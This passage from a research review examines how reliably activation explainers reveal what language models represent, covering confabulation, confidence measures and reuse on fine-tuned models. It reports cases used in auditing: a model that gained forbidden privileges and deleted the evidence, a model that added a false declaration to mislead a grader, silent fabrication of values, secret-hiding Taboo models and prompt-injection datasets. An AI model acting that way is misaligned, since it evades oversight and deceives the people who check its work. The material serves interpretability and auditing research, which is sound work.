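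Asking for any random number instead of an odd one could separate these explanations. A model that believed in a penalty should avoid even numbers, while a model that had lost track of the reward should return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers. But the experiment would need a more stable setting, because the share of even answers varied with the size of the reward and other small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

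### When a model makes up an answer

Claims about dishonesty are even harder to test, because the same action can be honest or dishonest depending on what the model knows. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gained privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. A known-groups test could compare these explanations with explanations from transcripts where a model deletes temporary files during ordinary work. If those also mentioned avoiding detection, the original explanations would be poor evidence of a motive.

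In the researchers' test of silent fabrication, Qwen3-8B makes up a missing value in a clerical task and doesn't admit it. This test comes closer to having known answers to check the explanations against. For each case, the researchers sampled 48 explanations of the activations around the invented value. A judge scored each explanation from 0 to 10 on how clearly it indicated that the value was made up, and the researchers reported the share that scored at least 7. This was sensible, because counting a transcript whenever any of its 48 explanations reached 7 would have produced many more false alarms.

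They also averaged the activations over several neighbouring tokens before explaining them. Averaging over more tokens revealed the fabrication more often, until the average extended beyond the invented value and the rate fell. Any averaging made the results worse for the Taboo models' secret words, because the word showed up mainly at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The explanations of invented values therefore seem to reflect something present throughout the value, but this could be the value's artificial look rather than the model's knowledge that it is false. A good control would be invented values that Qwen had copied from a user without knowing they were false.

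The largest problem is still the variation between training seeds. An auditor with only one NLA for a model couldn't tell whether a low score meant the model was unaware of the fabrication or the NLA was bad at revealing it. Training several NLAs would help, but each one requires its own reinforcement-learning run.

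## Telling confabulated claims from true ones in use

An auditor reading an explanation of a real model's activation usually has only the transcript to check it against, because nobody planted a known answer and running a steering experiment on every sentence would take too long. A few signs that are quick to check can still help the auditor judge how likely a claim is to be true, though each misses some kind of error.

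### Themes, names and quotations

The quickest sign that a claim may be confabulated is how specific it is, because more specific claims are wrong more often. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA is accurate on 64% of themes, 28% of entities and 24% of details. At those rates, a reader can expect "the text concerns the Joseon dynasty" to be right about two times in three, and "the text mentions a figure named Jungjong" to be wrong about seven times in ten.

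The likely reason is that a theme runs through a whole text, so most of the text's activations encode some information about it, while a name may occur only once, hundreds of tokens earlier. If the activation encodes only the theme, the verbalizer still writes in the detailed style of its warm-start summaries and adds a likely name. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that most false claims were at least related to the text.

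Pressing an explainer for detail can lead it to confabulate. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to falsify, and that the oracles confidently made things up when the researchers pushed them to be specific.

Sometimes an explanation contradicts itself, which shows that some of its details are invented. One that Lek and colleagues quote gives three different real names for Jonn Hart. Two of the invented surnames, Gellell and Ellzell, look a bit like the true one, Grizzell, so the activation may have contained some information about it. A reader could reasonably conclude that the text gives somebody's real name, but shouldn't believe any of the three.

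These rates are for one NLA. The released open-model NLAs produce many more false claims, so an auditor should grade a sample of explanations from the explainer in use. A low error rate on themes also doesn't show whether the themes are informative.

### Claims that recur across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of the earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones. This makes sense if the verbalizer generates an invented name from many candidates, because it is then unlikely to generate the same one twice, while information actually in the activations tends to persist across tokens.

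Recurrence should raise confidence only moderately. Suppose that true claims were twice as likely to recur as false ones. A claim about an entity, with a 28% chance of being true to begin with, would then have this chance after recurring:

$$\frac{0.28 \times 2}{0.28 \times 2 + 0.72 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

It would still be more likely false than true.

Neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so whatever causes the verbalizer to make a false claim at one token may cause the same error at the next. In a conversation about designing evaluations, for example, explanations could refer to evaluations at many consecutive tokens even if the model did not suspect it was being evaluated.

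A claim that appears only once can still be true. The Taboo secrets that Bazzani and Mossing looked for showed up mainly at a single token, so a reader who required claims to recur would have rejected the right answer.

The sensible test is whether a claim recurs for as long as the state it describes should last. The topic of a text should show up almost everywhere, and a plan to deceive should show up before the deception. But a model that detects an error in a tool's output might represent the error at only one token, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done with the rigged calculation tool.

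### Deleting a claim

An auditor can also check a claim quickly with the reconstructor by deleting the claim, rebuilding the activation and seeing how much the error rises. Deleting a true claim usually raises the error more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting false but relevant claims raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held on average but were noisy in individual transcripts, so the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak verifier of single claims.

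As the second pattern shows, a false claim that is close to the truth can help the reconstructor, and readers have the most trouble spotting such claims.

The post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* makes a stronger argument against this sign. Its author trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B, and a judge found that about 90% of the specific claims were unsupported by the source text. The author then replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in 400 explanations with others of the same kind, which lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was larger on Anthropic's released NLA (0.394 against 0.103). The author concludes that the reconstructor depends on false details.

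That may be so, but the test changed true and false specifics together. The quotations would include the last words of the source text, which NLAs often get right and which account for much of the reconstruction, so the 10% of specifics that were true could have caused much of the drop. A cleaner test would replace only the false ones. Flipping one claim at a time, as in the audits described earlier, usually barely changes the score, which is another reason not to rely on this sign for a single sentence.

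### Agreement among samples

An auditor can also sample several explanations of the same activation and keep only the claims on which they agree. Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's accuracy on Taboo from 46.6% to 94.3% by requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree, but only 19.4% of the cases met that requirement.

By these figures, about 35% of the answers that the filter rejected were right. Low agreement was therefore only weak evidence against an answer on this task, although high agreement was good evidence for one.

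The filter can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes consistently. If one answer has probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that at least eight of ten samples give it is

$$P(\text{at least 8 of 10}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

This comes to about 5% when $p$ is 0.5 and 93% when $p$ is 0.9. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Sampling measures how concentrated the oracle's probabilities are, and they can be concentrated on a default answer or a stereotype. The explainer that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, after the target had learned that he was French, would probably have given the same answer in all ten samples.

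Agreement among the oracle's repeated answers is more informative when the wording of the question varies as well as the random seed, since a mistake caused by the wording may then disappear. It also helps to ask the same question about activations from unrelated texts. If the oracle gives the same answer just as consistently for those, the answer is a default that doesn't depend on the activations.

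### Five ways to measure confidence

Agreement is one of five measures of confidence that Torrielli and colleagues compared on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles. They used AUC to judge how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. They also tested calibration, which is whether the confidence matches the accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

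$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. The table shows the range across the four oracles.

| Measure of confidence | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each word on a list of 20 candidates | 0.922–0.959 | 0.078–0.131 |
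| Agreement among 20 sampled answers, at the default temperature | 0.724–0.887 | 0.057–0.177 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 0.666–0.905 | 0.037–0.255 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 0.635–0.813 | 0.069–0.425 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.404–0.531 | 0.562–0.783 |

Scoring a list of candidates separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method on every oracle. At least nine in ten of the more confident half of these answers were right. But every list in the study included the secret word, and an auditor's list might not.

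Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle almost always gave 100 but was right only 21.7% of the time, so its calibration error was 0.783. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to give slightly higher numbers to wrong answers than to right ones. In one pair of examples where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen oracle rated both a right and a wrong answer at 100%, while agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

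Although "very high" was nearly always the most likely label, its probability still gave some information about the oracles' uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the written number reflects chat models' tendency to express high confidence whatever the question.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates or labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues recommend sorting the answers by agreement, or by the probability of the written answer, and checking the top ones by hand. Sorting by probability needs one answer instead of twenty and works about as well. Both measures were usually lower for answers that just repeated a word from the question or the target's prompt, so these common errors should mostly rank below the right answers.

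Labelled examples can correct a measure's calibration, but the correction may not carry over to new secrets. On Qwen3-8B, a standard correction reduced the calibration error for the written answer's probability to 0.018 when the test used the same secret words, but only to 0.128 when it used different ones. Since the correction transfers poorly even between secret words, an auditor shouldn't expect it to transfer to claims about motives.

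A lack of agreement doesn't show that the activation lacks the information either. When none of the 20 samples named the secret word, scoring the candidates still found it 23% to 30% of the time.

### Claims about the text and claims about thinking

Nearly all the figures for NLAs come from claims that researchers could check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their confabulation results don't cover claims about what the model is thinking. Denamganaï tested only claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the conversation, and calls this the easiest case.

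There are two reasons to expect claims about the model's thinking to be less accurate than claims about the text. The writer of the warm-start summaries saw only the text, so the verbalizer was first trained on mostly true claims about the text and guesses about the model's thoughts. A suspicion or motive may also account for little of the activation's variance, in which case the reconstruction reward would do little to correct a wrong guess.

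But claims about thinking could also be more accurate than claims about themes. An activation records what the model has computed at one point. It may no longer contain a name from two paragraphs earlier but still contain what the model needs for its next word, so an explanation could get the name wrong and still be right about the plan. The 64% figure for themes is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for claims about thinking.

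The signs may also work differently for claims about what the model is thinking. General claims about a text are often right because the evidence for them is spread over many tokens. "The model suspects a trap" sounds just as general, but the evidence for a belief may not be spread out in the same way. Repetition is ambiguous too, since explanations may keep mentioning traps because the text is about one. An auditor who applies these signs to claims about thinking assumes that they still work there, which nobody has tested properly.

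### Rewarding true claims

Several groups have tried to reduce confabulation at its source. Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction reward, while others reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing's judge scored the accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 9, and they added this score $s$ to the usual reward:

$$r = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

They chose $\beta$ so that the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. A short final phase of training with this reward made explanations more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. For a music listing tagged "indie, folk, psychedelic", the standard NLA produced "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while the NLA trained with this reward for longer produced "Music listing involving release or artist context".

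The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, but the verbalizer could still score higher by being vague. Suppose that a true claim earns one point, a false one loses one point and a vague one earns nothing. At the Opus 4.6 rates, naming an entity would score $0.28 - 0.72 = -0.44$ points on average, and stating a theme would score $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. The verbalizer would therefore do best to state themes and leave out names until it gets better at reading them. Leaving out names is partly an improvement for an auditor, because a missing name does less harm than a wrong one. The short phase of supervision raised the judge's vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

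The drop in the NLA's ability to name injected concepts is more worrying. A plausible explanation is that rewarding the verbalizer for agreeing with the text trains it to leave out concepts that are in the activation but not in the text, as injected concepts are. That training would affect reports of an unspoken suspicion in the same way.

The judge's instructions may add to this problem. Claims about the model's inner state are not supposed to affect the score, but the instructions reserve the lowest score for explanations that are "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable". An explanation that consists mainly of such claims could therefore score as badly as one full of errors.

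*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* uses a simpler reward that needs no judge. A program extracts names, numbers and similar specifics from an explanation and computes the share that appear word for word in the source. Over 800 training steps this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. Ten language-model judges also compared pairs of explanations and preferred those written after this training 83.6% of the time. In a similar comparison of explanations from before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, they preferred the later ones only 54.5% of the time.

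So accuracy and reconstruction don't have to conflict, at least for this model. But the share of matching names can overstate accuracy. "Bob lent Alice a book" would score 100% for a text in which Alice lent the book to Bob. Quoting more of the source or naming fewer things could also raise an explanation's share.

### Asking oracles questions they can answer

Bauer and colleagues changed the questions used to train activation oracles. They suspected that questions in the LatentQA data are often about details of a prompt that are hard to recover from the activations. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess, because a likely guess is the best it can do.

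Their replacement dataset uses reasoning that the target model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On AObench, where 0 is chance, switching to this dataset raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as using activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435.

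The new data at first lowered the score for avoiding hallucinations, since more specific claims give the judge more to object to. The score then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the researchers added the other changes. Answers also became more specific, so the improvement didn't come just from the oracle being vague. But the score averages four tests, one of which is predicting the numbers in a sum, so part of the gain may come from the oracle reading activations better rather than inventing less.

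They found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions they gave the oracle, so an auditor can reduce hallucinations without retraining and should supply more than one activation where possible.

### AVPO's two-stage readout

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or read it correctly and then answered badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. In its method, AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), one model rebuilds the source text from a single activation without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone, so anyone can inspect what it was given.

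The first model starts by learning to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. The researchers then sample eight reconstructions of each text. They score each one on whether it supports correct answers about the gist and the details, and on how well its names and numbers match the source. Preference training makes the better reconstructions more probable than the worse ones. With a small Qwen model reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the average score on questions rose from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best rival method.

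Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients, a type of text that was not in the training data.

| Method | Right name | Invented name | Right sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| LatentQA explainer | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| No information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 70% |

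AVPO invents far fewer names, but mostly because it rarely gives a name at all. The rate of invented names was already low before preference training, which raised it slightly. The two-stage design is the more likely cause, since a model that reads a text containing no name can decline to answer, while the oracles nearly always produce something. Preference training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to chance and made the reconstructions much more repetitive.

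AVPO is designed for text inversion, so its output can't reveal a belief or plan that isn't in the text. An auditor who has the transcript gains little from an inexact copy. The method may be more useful as the inverter in a control for other explainers.

### When a warning sign becomes a training target

Training an explainer to make fewer false claims about the text can remove a warning sign without making its claims about the model's thinking more reliable. Suppose an explanation makes eight claims about the text, six of them false, and two about the model's thinking. A reader who checks the eight will rightly distrust the two about thinking. Now suppose a factuality reward cuts the six errors to one without affecting the claims about thinking. The explanation has improved, but the same check now gives the reader unwarranted confidence in those two claims.

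Other signs would fail in similar ways if used as rewards. A verbalizer rewarded for agreement among its samples could repeat the same wrong name in all of them, and one rewarded for recurrence could produce the same stock phrase at every token. Dingeto's reward for grounded claims already failed this way, when the verbalizer learned to repackage its sentences.

Zhao and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they compared rewards. Rewarding only the gist improved answers about both gist and details, but the score for matching the source's names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201. Rewarding only those matches raised the score to 0.242 but barely improved the answers.

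Using a judge to reward good explanations in general has the same problem, because the judge has to recognise them. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a rubric that included whether an answer was specific and whether it changed when the oracle received activations from a different context. Some scores improved and others got worse. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting a judge to reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

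Developers should therefore keep at least one sign out of both the reward and the choice of when to stop training, so that it can serve as a check. They should also remeasure the error rates after any change to the training. For instance, the Opus 4.6 figures for themes and names would no longer apply to an NLA that had learned to leave out doubtful names.

### Deciding what to believe about one explanation

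For example, an auditor could work through the NLA explanations of the script in which Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

1. *Split the explanation and sort the claims.* One claim is about the text: the script contains a false declaration. Another is about a belief, that a grader will read the script. The last is about a motive, that the line is there to mislead the grader.
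2. *Check what the transcript can settle.* The false declaration is there for anyone to see. This confirms that the explanation is on topic, but it is poor evidence for the belief or the motive.
3. *Repeat the reading.* The auditor samples ten explanations at the same token and a few at the tokens around it. If the model wrote the line in order to mislead, references to a grader should appear as the line begins and not only after it. If only one explanation in ten mentions a grader, the claim stays a lead.
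4. *Find out what the transcript alone suggests.* A language model that reads the transcript without the activation may well guess that the line is meant for a checker. If it does, the explanation has added little. In the CHIVE tests, Anthropic found that access to an explainer didn't improve predictions of what influenced a model's behaviour.
5. *Look for a case where the claim should be false.* The auditor runs the NLA on scripts in which the same declaration is true. If the explanations still describe a trick, the NLA is reacting to the declaration and not to a motive.
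6. *Match the conclusion to its use.* A claim that has passed only the first three steps is good enough to justify searching the training data for tasks that reward such declarations. Reporting that the model tried to deceive its grader would require the fourth and fifth steps too, and preferably an experiment that changes whether the model expects to be graded.

Based on the evidence described here, the auditor can report the macro and the false declaration as facts. The belief in a grader is a reasonable hypothesis, and the motive is unproven.

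## Checking whether a validation carries over to another model

Auditors will rarely use an explainer on the exact model, layer and kind of text that researchers tested it on. Training a new explainer for every fine-tuned copy of a model is expensive, so auditors will want to reuse the one they have. Psychologists have a similar problem when they give a test to people unlike those they developed it on. For example, many depression questionnaires ask about tiredness, but cancer patients are often tired without being depressed, so the same score can mean something different for them.

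A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of an attribute have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(X \mid \theta, g) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\theta$ is the attribute and $g$ is the group. For an explainer, $X$ is what it reports, $\theta$ is what the target model represents, and $g$ can be the target model, the layer or the kind of text.

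Invariance can fail because the explainer is less sensitive in one group or raises more false alarms there, and either difference can distort a comparison. Suppose an NLA-based measure finds suspicion of being tested in 20% of one model's transcripts and 10% of its successor's. The successor may be less suspicious, but the rates may also differ because its NLA misses more suspicion or because the first model's NLA raises more false alarms.

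### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned copy

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied Anthropic's four released NLAs to fine-tuned copies of their targets without retraining. The copies included 20 Taboo models for each target, each with its own secret word. To see how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, the researchers ran each copy and its original on the same prompts and computed the activation shift:

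$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{fine-tuned}}, h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two activations after rescaling them to the same length, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as a typical neutral prompt's activation lies from the average. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE for the Taboo models, on neutral sentences and on prompts that ask for the secret word.

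| Original model | Shift, neutral | Shift, secret | FVE change, neutral | FVE change, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Only the NLA for Llama, the largest model, lost much FVE. Llama's activations shifted the most, and its NLA also lost more FVE per unit of shift than the others did. But Llama's NLA had started from a higher FVE, so even its worst scores were comparable to the Qwen NLA's scores on the original Qwen.

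If the explanations had described only what the original model's activations contained, FVE should have fallen by roughly the size of the shift. It fell by much less, so the NLAs probably captured much of what fine-tuning had changed. The gains for Qwen are harder to interpret. The researchers used the original model's variance to compute FVE for every copy, so FVE could have risen simply because fine-tuning made the activations easier to reconstruct.

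These copies had all been lightly fine-tuned. The Qwen NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. An auditor therefore can't tell whether an old NLA will work on a model just from knowing that the model is a fine-tuned copy. Measuring the activation shift is a first check that takes little compute, but it should be done on the kind of prompts the auditor cares about, since all four models would have looked safe on neutral prompts.

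*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests more directly whether the explanations still reveal what fine-tuning added, which a good FVE doesn't show. The test used twelve Taboo models, three made from each of the same four originals, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The unchanged verbalizers named the secret word at 14% of token positions for Llama, 20% for Qwen, 26% for Gemma-3-12B and 27% for Gemma-3-27B. On text that was identical for all three words, they named another model's word at no more than 2.8% of positions.

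So the verbalizers still worked, including the one for Llama, but their sensitivity varied by word. The verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B named "snow" at 34% of positions and "ship" at 19%. The original models have no secret to find, so these rates can't show how much sensitivity the verbalizers lost when moved to a copy.

Further training can change these differences between words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen NLA on activation differences from six Taboo models and tested it on seven others. Its average rate of naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, but it still rarely named "flag" or "flame". It also no longer mentioned "leaf" for any model, and it began mentioning "snow" in up to 12.6% of explanations for several models with other secret words. Error rates measured before the training would have been wrong for "leaf" and "snow".

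### Oracles with blind spots for one concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a new explainer on a fine-tuned copy of a model can be worse than reusing the original model's explainer. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), trained an activation oracle on each copy's activations, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original model.

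The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word, averaged over the five words. In some tests the target was giving a hint. In others it had to produce a fixed sentence, such as "I understand", so that the text contained no clue to the word.

| Training of the copies | Target's reply | Oracle for the original model | Oracle for a copy with another word | Oracle for a copy with the same word |
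|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo data only | Hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Taboo data only | Fixed sentence | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Half ordinary chat | Hint | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Half ordinary chat | Fixed sentence | 84% | 33% | 15% |

The oracles expected to be specialists were the worst at naming their own copy's word. The drop from 94% to 71% is a more general loss, and the further drop to 35% is a blind spot for a particular concept. With the fixed sentence, nearly all of the loss was general. Mixing ordinary chat into the copies' training reduced both losses. Another set of copies was trained to refuse requests for the secret. For these copies, all the oracles did badly on hints, with average scores of 44%, 39% and 37%, and the blind spot mostly disappeared.

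The blind spots may have come from how the oracles were trained. Every oracle learned from the same questions and answers, which had nothing to do with the copies' secrets. While training on the "leaf" copy, an oracle always received activations that carried a trace of "leaf", but mentioning leaves almost never helped it answer. It could have learned to ignore the trace.

NLAs could develop the same problem. If fine-tuning adds a similar component to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add it back even when the explanation doesn't mention it, so mentioning it doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence about Carthage from the Qwen NLA's explanations for much the same reason. This is only a prediction, but it is a reason to be careful about training an NLA solely on the model under audit.

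### How the researchers found the missing information

The original model's oracle could name the secret word, which is the simplest evidence that the activations still contained it. Bersia and Gaintseva also subtracted the original model's average activation from each copy's and converted the difference into scores for words. On hint prompts, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" ranked in or near the top ten of about 152,000 vocabulary entries for the copies trained only on Taboo data.

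They then looked inside the oracles and found that information about the hidden word reached the oracle for the "leaf" copy but not its answer. A probe on that oracle's hidden states was 93% accurate at identifying which of the five words the target was hiding, about the same as a probe on the original model's oracle. But when they converted the hidden states into word scores, the typical rank of "leaf" was 3 in the original model's oracle and about 8,800 in the "leaf" oracle.

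The probe could have learned to recognise individual copies rather than the concept, because there were only a few copies for each word and activations from the same copy appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers acknowledge this problem for their probes on the target models, and it seems to apply inside the oracles too.

The researchers got stronger evidence by removing each oracle's own fine-tuning from six layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word for all five oracles, by factors of 1.5 to 3, which would be hard to explain if the information had been missing. The recovery was only partial, though. For "leaf", the probability rose from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the original model's oracle.

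The blind spot also depended on which oracle was used when a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". On hint prompts, the original model's oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The "leaf" oracle gave them 0.011 and 0.239, so it lost most of its sensitivity to "leaf" but only about a quarter of its sensitivity to "moon". The "moon" oracle gave them 0.069 and 0.143, so it lost more than half its sensitivity to "moon" and none to "leaf".

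The "leaf" oracle's confidence gave no useful warning of the problem. In one set of hint prompts, it gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the original model's oracle did, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. Bersia and Gaintseva don't report how the oracles did on a general benchmark, but an average score could easily hide such a loss. An oracle that names each of 19 words 90% of the time and one other word 14% of the time still averages 86%.

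### Other layers and other kinds of text

An explainer can also become more or less sensitive when it reads a different layer. To detect the secret words that show up best in early layers, Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 together but still reconstructs only layer 24. It was more sensitive to those words and did about as well or better on the other tests. An auditor using it doesn't have to choose a single layer, but training still rewards whatever helps reconstruct layer 24.

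Changing the text can matter even more. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* covers two datasets of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. On the first, a judge found signs of an injected instruction 13 to 66 times more often inside the attacker's text than elsewhere in the same message. On the second, the judge found signs of an attack slightly less often when the attack had succeeded than when it had failed. The prompts in that dataset tell the model to protect an access code, and the judge also counted explanations of a model obeying this instruction as signs of an attack.

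The judge's question differed between the datasets, so the verbalizer may not be the cause. An auditor would still be misled, because the result depends on the verbalizer, the judge and the question together. The combination needs to be checked on each kind of text.

### Other model families

Moving an explainer to an unrelated model changes the format of the activations as well as their content. Even after training on Llama's activations, Ministral never scored above 0.20 on the six fact tasks of Li and colleagues. Llama scored between 0.30 and 0.83 when it explained its own activations from the same layer. On the currency task, Ministral scored 0.00 and Llama scored 0.78.

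A better connection between the models may solve much of this. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single explainer with a small adapter for each target model and layer. The adapter converts activations into vectors that the explainer can process like tokens, so researchers can add a new target by training only an adapter. On classification, fact retrieval and summaries, the method was competitive with explainers built from the target model itself, so the low scores for Ministral don't show that explaining activations across model families is impossible.

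These tasks can show that the adapter transmits information, but an explainer could do well on them by recovering the input text. A new adapter also creates a new instrument, even if the explainer stays the same. The new adapter might transmit the topic of a text well but lose a faint suspicion that the old target's adapter preserved.

### A minimal set of checks for a new target

Repeating every validation for every model would cost too much. A smaller set of checks would cover the failures described here:

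1. Measure the activation shift and the FVE on prompts like those in the audit. A large shift or a sharp fall in FVE is a reason not to reuse the explainer. An unrelated model has no original to compare with, so only the FVE applies there.
2. Plant about ten concepts in the new target, as close as possible to what the audit is looking for, and confirm with a probe that they are present at the chosen layer and tokens. Inject each one into 30 texts and report its detection rate separately. Even if the explainer finds a concept all 30 times, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.
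3. Run the same texts without the concepts, and with the wrong ones, to get a false-alarm rate for each concept.
4. If the explainer was trained on the new target, also run the original model's explainer on the same activations. Look for concepts that only the original model's explainer reports.
5. Repeat the second and third checks on each kind of text in the audit, such as chats, code and long agent transcripts.

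The fourth check matters because a blind spot is likely to affect whatever fine-tuning added throughout the model, and the auditor doesn't know what that is. Testing ten planted concepts would probably miss the blind spot. Comparing two explainers doesn't require guessing the concept, but it works only if the original model's explainer can still read the copy's activations.

The tests may need changing too. For example, Bazzani and Mossing point out that their hint test only works on a model that sometimes follows misleading hints.

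### When silence is evidence

An explainer's failure to mention a concept is evidence that the concept is absent only if the explainer would probably have mentioned it had it been present. The odds that a concept is present, after the explainer has not mentioned it, are

$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose there is an even chance that a model is hiding the word "leaf", and that false alarms never happen. On hint prompts, the original model's oracle named "leaf" 90% of the time, so an answer without the word would lower the probability from 50% to 9%. The "leaf" oracle named it only 14% of the time, so an answer without the word would lower the probability only to 46%. An auditor who knew only that an oracle had not named "leaf" couldn't tell which probability applied.

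The absence of any mention of deception in an explanation can be even weaker evidence that a reply is honest. In the token-selection study, a judge found signs of deception in 3.3% of explanations from Gemma-3-27B's lying replies and 0.4% of those from its honest ones. For a reply that has a 50% chance of being a lie, one explanation without such signs lowers that chance to 49.3%. Fifty such explanations would lower it to about 19% if they were independent, but explanations from one reply usually aren't.

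The explainer's sensitivity has to be measured on the same concept, target model, layer and kind of text as the audit. A high detection rate for "moon" doesn't make the absence of "leaf" from an explanation informative, and a high rate for injected deception may not apply to deception that a model learned during ordinary training. Nobody has measured an explainer's sensitivity to deception learned this way, so an auditor should give little weight to the absence of deception from its explanations.
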